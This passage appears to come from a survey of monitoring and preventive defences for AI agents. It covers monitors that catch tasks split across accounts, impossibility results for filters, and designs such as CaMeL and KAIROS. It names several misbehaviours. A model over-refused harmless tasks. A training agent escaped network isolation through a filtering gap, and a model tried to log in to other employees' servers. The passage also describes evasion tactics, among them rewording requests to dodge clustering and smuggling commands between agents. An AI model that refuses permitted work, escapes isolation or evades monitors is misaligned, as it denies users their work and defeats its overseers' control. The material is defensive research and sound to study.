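Here are the results for three monitors built on the same model, Gemma 4. Each column uses the threshold that gives its best result.

| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks flagged | First flag in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation as context | 94% | 43% |
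| Passages that a model extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Splitting a task within one conversation hides it only partly. The monitor that read one message at a time still flagged most of the split tasks, because the agent's actions eventually look harmful even when the requests don't.

Most of the badly timed flags again came too early, often on preparatory steps. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found only one where the conversation contained nothing harmful so far. The exact start of the harm is also uncertain. A language model labeled it, and a second model that labeled 40 of the runs marked the same message in 67.5% of them. When the researchers counted flags up to four messages early as in time for five of their monitors, the in-time rates rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

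The early flags are a bigger problem when the agent was about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful runs but changed them so that the agent refuses at message E. With most of the models they tried, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

Splitting a harmful task among several accounts hides it much better than splitting it within one conversation, because no single transcript contains the whole task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and disguised the work as small, innocent-looking jobs. Anthropic discovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues also ran simulations in which a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack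 divided within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

Their own monitor keeps a memory across accounts:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system compares the conversation with groups of earlier conversations from all accounts and adds it to the most similar group.
3. If the request itself is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

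With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With only 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, so it catches a smaller share of attacks as harmless traffic grows. In a real service, attacks would probably be far rarer than 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, a sample with 272 harmful conversations would include 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would interrupt about 400 of them.

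Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor detects attacks about 30% earlier. But they count a missed attack as detected at its last step, and in this comparison the new monitor caught 85% of attacks while the standard one caught 68%. Part of the gain therefore comes from catching more attacks rather than the same attacks sooner. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because few of them needed the second model.

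The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks during two months of testing by people who could see how it worked, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. They could still delay detection by wording related requests differently, which scattered the requests among several groups.

How well such a monitor can work depends on how many other people ask for the same things. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Three requests from three accounts may come from one attacker who combines the answers or from three strangers with innocent projects. If the service sees the same data in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart, however much computation it uses.

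They calculate what this costs. Suppose each piece of a task is also something that ordinary users request, and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs. The cheapest way to stop a task is to block the piece that the fewest other users want. Let D be the number of harmless requests for that piece, added up over all tasks, and B the number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks on average. If the attacker tries each piece once, then on the least protected task the success rate is at least

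1 − B/D.

The researchers' dataset has 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A monitor allowed to block 1% of the harmless requests (about 114) could reduce the attacker's success rate only to about 94%. To stop every attack, it would have to block 17.5% of them (D = 1,998). Repeated attempts make defense harder.

Sun and colleagues also tested a version of the grouping monitor from Brown and colleagues, and it couldn't stop the attacks within the permitted false-alarm rates. The two results are compatible because the harmless traffic in the earlier tests came from general programming and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues deliberately created harmless requests for exactly the pieces an attacker needs. Traffic on a real service probably falls somewhere between the two, and where it falls may depend on the kind of attack.

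If a service knew who combines the answers, its monitor could wait until one person was about to receive the last missing piece and block only that request. This would stop every attack without blocking any harmless request. No service has such complete knowledge, but reliable identity checks would bring services closer to it.

### Facts outside the text

Sometimes whether an action is harmful depends on a fact that isn't in any transcript. Suppose the lender's assistant receives an invoice in Kestrel's name with a new bank account number. The assistant should pay it if Kestrel has changed banks, but if the invoice is forged, the money goes to a thief. The assistant's messages and actions could be identical in both cases, so no monitor could tell them apart, however carefully it read. Phoning Kestrel could settle the question, and a gate can require that call before the first payment to any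 new account.

In other cases, the text contains everything relevant, but working out its consequences may be impossible. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to filters that must decide whether a program written by a language model is harmful. It uses Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

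Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that no filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it silently and then deletes the lender's customer records. The program is harmful if and only if the computation eventually stops. A filter that classified all such programs correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

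The argument assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time, and that the filter must be right about all of them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers and outputs are limited, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They therefore give a second argument that covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code to its output, that the user may know the code, and that a coded harmful text is as forbidden as the original. Any harmless-looking text stands for a harmful one under some code, so a filter that doesn't know which code the user has must forbid everything or nothing.

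This second argument allows for every conceivable code, so even a weather report is suspect, because some code would turn it into instructions for a weapon. The proof requires only that such a code exist, and does not show how likely it is that anyone used it. A monitor that also reads the user's request may find the instructions for the code there, although the user can try to hide those too.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

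Even when a perfect filter exists, it might take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove results of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else is believed to need about t squarings, one after another, and extra computers don't help.

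Their first theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. It states that for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt, behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the model is built to look for puzzles and follow the instructions hidden behind them.

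A monitor that reads the reply could still recognize the harmful text midway, because in the proof the model answers the hidden instruction as if the user had asked it openly.

A second theorem concerns filters that read the output. For every language model, there is a modified model and a definition of harm under which no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs from those of the original, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The harmful output is an ordinary-looking text that hides a message behind a puzzle too hard for any efficient program to solve. A human reader couldn't extract the message either. The output is harmful by definition, which Ball and colleagues interpret as representing consequences that emerge in the world but that nobody could have calculated. The theorem shows that such a combination of model and harm can exist, but not that a weapons recipe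 or a leaked customer file is this hard to detect.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that no method of building fast filters outside a model works for every possible model and every definition of harm. This is narrower than their own conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

### Why ordinary harms can still be detected

All these theorems are about perfect or worst-case performance. A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still make a mistake less than once in a billion replies if the model almost never writes those texts.

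Amer and colleagues prove that undecidability sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate. For any error rate, however small, some finite list of texts covers all but that fraction of what the model writes. If the rate is one in a million, a filter that passes only the permitted texts on the list never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a million replies. This filter is impractical because the list would be far too long to compile. Experiments are needed to measure how often real monitors miss ordinary harms.

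Attackers look for texts that a filter gets wrong, so a low average error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't reduce the probability σ that an attacker's request gets a harmful output past the filter. If an attacker makes a fraction α of all requests and each success causes damage of at least λ, the expected damage per request is at least ασλ.

Checking actions avoids part of the problem, even against an attacker. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will take a forbidden action, but Amer and colleagues point out that a gate that checks every action can still enforce the ban exactly. The lender can therefore run a script written by its assistant without predicting what it will do, as long as the script has no direct access to the bank and each transfer it requests goes through the gate for Rule B.

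## What has to be prevented before generation begins?

A gate can enforce the lender's daily payment cap because the proposed transfer contains all the evidence, the bank hasn't acted yet, and blocking the transfer does no damage. If any of these conditions isn't met, stopping the assistant midway isn't enough, and the lender has to act before the run starts by changing what the assistant can access, changing what its tools do, or choosing a model with different training.

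### When a stop comes too late or does harm

Write e and h for the two ends of the in-time window (the first sufficient evidence and the last chance to prevent the harm), and d for the monitor's delay in steps. A stop can come in time only if

e + d ≤ h,

and it is worthwhile only if it does less damage than the harm it prevents. Stopping midway is therefore insufficient under three conditions:

- Late evidence: e comes after h. If the assistant pays a forged invoice in Kestrel's name, the proof may arrive weeks later, when the real Kestrel asks for its money.
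- Instant damage: the first harmful token or action does the damage, so any delay is too long. One email is enough to leak a customer's file. A gate removes the delay by holding the email, but it has only one chance to judge it correctly.
- A harmful stop: the stop comes in time but causes damage of its own, for instance when the assistant has withdrawn a customer's savings and not yet deposited them.

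Some measures taken before generation make the agent unable to perform the harmful action, so nobody needs evidence of it. Others delay h or make it harmless to stop.

### Narrower permissions

Narrow permissions limit an agent to the tools, recipients and data that its task requires. This helps both when evidence of harm appears late and when the damage is instant, because nobody has to recognize an action that the agent can't take.

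To enforce Rule A without recognizing customer records, the lender could give the assistant an email tool that accepts only names from an approved address book. The assistant then could not email an unapproved address, whatever the text contained. This works only if the assistant cannot edit the address book and has no other way to send data out, such as a web form or a public link.

The address book is stricter than Rule A because it also blocks harmless email to strangers. At step 6 of the day's run, for example, the assistant has to answer a loan applicant who isn't in the book. A separate tool could send the applicant one of two fixed letters, an approval or a refusal, neither of which can include anyone's file.

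Limiting what the assistant can read helps with Rule D. If the assistant never sees the ethnicity field, it receives identical inputs for two applications that differ only in that field, so the chance of a refusal is the same for both. Names and neighborhoods can still reveal ethnicity, and the lender has to keep the field elsewhere to check for that.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares how well several upstream measures stop attacks hidden in tool outputs. The agent was GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo and GPT-4o on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent discovers its next steps as it works. The task columns show how many tasks the agent completed without an attack.

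| Measure | AgentDojo, successful attacks | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, successful attacks | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Permissions fitted to the task (Progent) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Instructions separated from data (CaMeL) | 0.2% | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Uncertain actions held back (KAIROS) | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

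In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tool calls the agent may make. On AgentDojo, these rules prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and lowered the task completion rate by 4.5 percentage points. On AgentDyn, they stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked nearly all the legitimate work, because permissions are hard to list before the task's steps are known. Letting a person approve extra permissions during the run would probably recover some of that work.

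### Auditing permissions before a run

A developer can look for excess permissions before an agent acts. CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests such audits on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The auditor sees the agent's task or role and its declared tools and permissions, and has to flag those the agent doesn't need.

Flagging every permission gives an F1 of 0.601, because about 43% of the permissions are excess. The best judge, a language model, reached 0.695. A scanner built from five word-matching rules scored 0.654, or 0.648 on the configurations that both it and the judge assessed. The scanner found 91% of the excess permissions, but only about half of its flags were correct, so removing every permission it flagged would break many tasks.

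Zhao and colleagues warn that these scores depend heavily on how each source got its labels:

- In three sources, with 661 configurations, a permission counts as excess if two language models agree that it is. Another model may score well because it shares their preferences.
- In the source called InjecAgent, the needed tool always comes first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest has a perfect F1 there without reading any names.
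- In the SWE-agent source, "excess" means that the agent didn't use the permission in one recorded run, although it might need it in another.

The judge scored 0.99 on InjecAgent, but between 0.36 and 0.74 on the sources that models had labeled. Zhao and colleagues count only two of the six sources as real evidence about the auditing methods. At this level of accuracy, an audit could give the lender's staff a list of permissions to ask about, but it shouldn't remove permissions by itself.

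### Separating instructions from data

An agent may need broad permissions, which an attacker can misuse by hiding an instruction in an email or a web page. The evidence can come late here, because the first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), prevents the text that an agent reads from adding steps to its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

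1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that calls the tools.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

If the lender asks its assistant to pay the day's invoices, the planning model might write this program before anyone opens the inbox:

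```
emails = read_inbox()
invoices = quarantined_model("List payees and amounts", emails)
for invoice in invoices:
    transfer(to=invoice.payee, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The stranger's request for the customer's file reaches only the quarantined model, and no line of the program sends a file. But a forged invoice could change the payee or the amount. To prevent that, the lender needs a policy, such as allowing transfers only to accounts on a supplier list.

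CaMeL stopped almost every AgentDojo attack in the comparison by Hempel and colleagues, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result: none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

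How much CaMeL lowers task success seems to depend on the model that writes the program. In a set of professional tasks without attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers had to add the output format to every tool description.

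Strict policies reduce usefulness further. *SPA* (2026) tested another system that plans first, with and without checks on where data may flow. Without the checks, four of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of its tasks. The checks stopped those four attacks but cut completed tasks to 29.0%. About half the runs ended in a rejection, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. This can happen when the agent pays an invoice, since the amount comes from an email.

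Leaving out the policies can be much worse with other attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded without policy checks. With the checks on, every attack failed, but usefulness fell sharply.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL without a data policy. The coordinator copied a summary of the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, and the summary contained a hidden command. The messaging agent treated the command as part of a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The coordinator can prevent this by passing the summary as separate data that the messaging agent's planning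 model can't read.

An attacker may also exploit steps that are already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click through web pages and other programs. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, and the average plan had about 40 branches. If one branch closes a cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally.

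### Cutting off the network

An agent with open network access can cause damage instantly, because a single request can send out a stolen file. Isolation confines the agent to a machine that can reach only approved addresses, or none.

After a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI strengthened the controls that separate its higher-risk workloads from the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also reduced standing privileges, access rights that stay active even when they aren't needed.

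The isolation failed at least once. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had disabled live internet access while training its most advanced models.

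A stored copy of the web goes out of date and can't accept a real booking or payment, so a model can't use one to practice those tasks as they work on live sites. Full isolation would make the lender's assistant useless, since it has to reach a bank and a mail server. The lender could instead run it behind a boundary that checks each request. The checks in the boundary Hempel and colleagues built added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. The boundary also covers scripts the agent writes and runs, which a check on named tools can miss.

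### Drafts and reversible transactions

Late evidence is less of a problem if someone can still undo the action. The assistant could save its emails as drafts for a person to send, or schedule payments for the next morning so that the lender can cancel them. Both make h later but slow the work.

KAIROS automates this kind of delay. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and writes the agent's file changes to a temporary copy. If a network request would change something outside the virtual machine, KAIROS can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply so the agent can keep working. Fixed rules release actions whose important values, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source. A judge model decides the uncertain cases once it can also see what the agent did next.

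Hempel and colleagues describe a programming agent following an online setup guide that tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the installation alone does not show that the script is harmful. KAIROS installs the script in the temporary copy, where it runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The fixed rules block that request, and the judge then discards the script.

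KAIROS completed at least as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but the tools were simulated, and the researchers specified in advance which were reversible. In runs without attacks, the judge increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7%.

Holding actions back lowers task success more when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack with KAIROS and 55.5% without protection. Tasks with one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, while those with two or more kept 62%. KAIROS can't delay a request for information the agent needs immediately, so the judge has to decide uncertain requests of this kind before they go out.

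Combining two actions into one transaction helps when stopping between them would cause harm. Ray's theorem rules out a gate for Rule C as long as the payment and the receipt are separate calls. The lender could replace the transfer tool with `pay_with_receipt(to, amount)`. The lender's software would then record the payment order and the receipt together, and send the receipt as soon as the bank confirms the payment.

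The rule can then become "no payment outside this tool", a safety property that a gate enforces by blocking every other kind of transfer. Stopping the assistant after a payment no longer prevents the supplier from getting a receipt, though the software may have to keep trying if the mail server is down. The lender loses some flexibility because the assistant can no longer word each receipt itself or send one receipt for several payments.

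### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Some harms come entirely from disclosing information. One detail may complete a weapons recipe, and a model could express it in a code that no monitor recognizes. A developer can reduce this risk by removing documents on the subject before training, so that the model doesn't learn the material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, about 300 million tokens, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. Filtering also denies the knowledge to researchers with a legitimate use for it.

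It would do little to enforce the lender's four rules. For instance, the assistant gets the customer's file through its tools, regardless of what was in the training data.

### Training the model itself

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions from sources without authority. A model that never starts a harmful action doesn't have to be stopped, so training can help when the evidence appears too late, when the damage is immediate, and when stopping partway would itself cause harm. However, training doesn't guarantee that the model will always refuse these requests or ignore these instructions.

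Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attack cases each, with no protection outside the model. They divided the work among several agents based on the same model.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

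These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much the training contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have resisted most attacks because it was too weak to carry them out, since it also failed at most of the users' tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be specific to the attacks in this benchmark. In a large test with attackers who adapted their methods, every frontier model failed at least some of the time.

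Training can cause needless refusals. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. That is hard to reconcile with its 69.1% completion rate, unless some refusals didn't end the task or the two figures come from different runs.

### Why monitoring is still necessary

Upstream measures can also fail, as the gap in OpenAI's network filter showed, and someone has to notice when they do. These measures also depend on predicting what an agent will need. Progent's results on AgentDyn show how much work a wrong prediction can block, and Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of that test because it fixes its program before the task begins.

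Separating instructions from data can't make every request safe, because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in the data. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill in a file. If an attacker can edit the file, the false payment details carry the same authority as the real ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems fail on much the same few cases, including this one, and interprets them as a limit of the whole approach. When attackers adapted their text to KAIROS, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a document. A person or monitor has to check whether the payment itself makes sense.

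Monitoring can also make strict rules practical. Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS without its judge model and without holding actions back, so that it refused everything its fixed rules couldn't clear. The attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.1% for the full system. In this test, the rules provided the security, while the judge allowed harmless tasks that the rules alone would have blocked.

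Monitoring real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures that its tests before deployment had missed and that appeared when staff used a model internally. The company paused access, added safeguards including a monitoring system, and then retested the model in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running servers and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. The test covered only situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would catch a new kind of failure.
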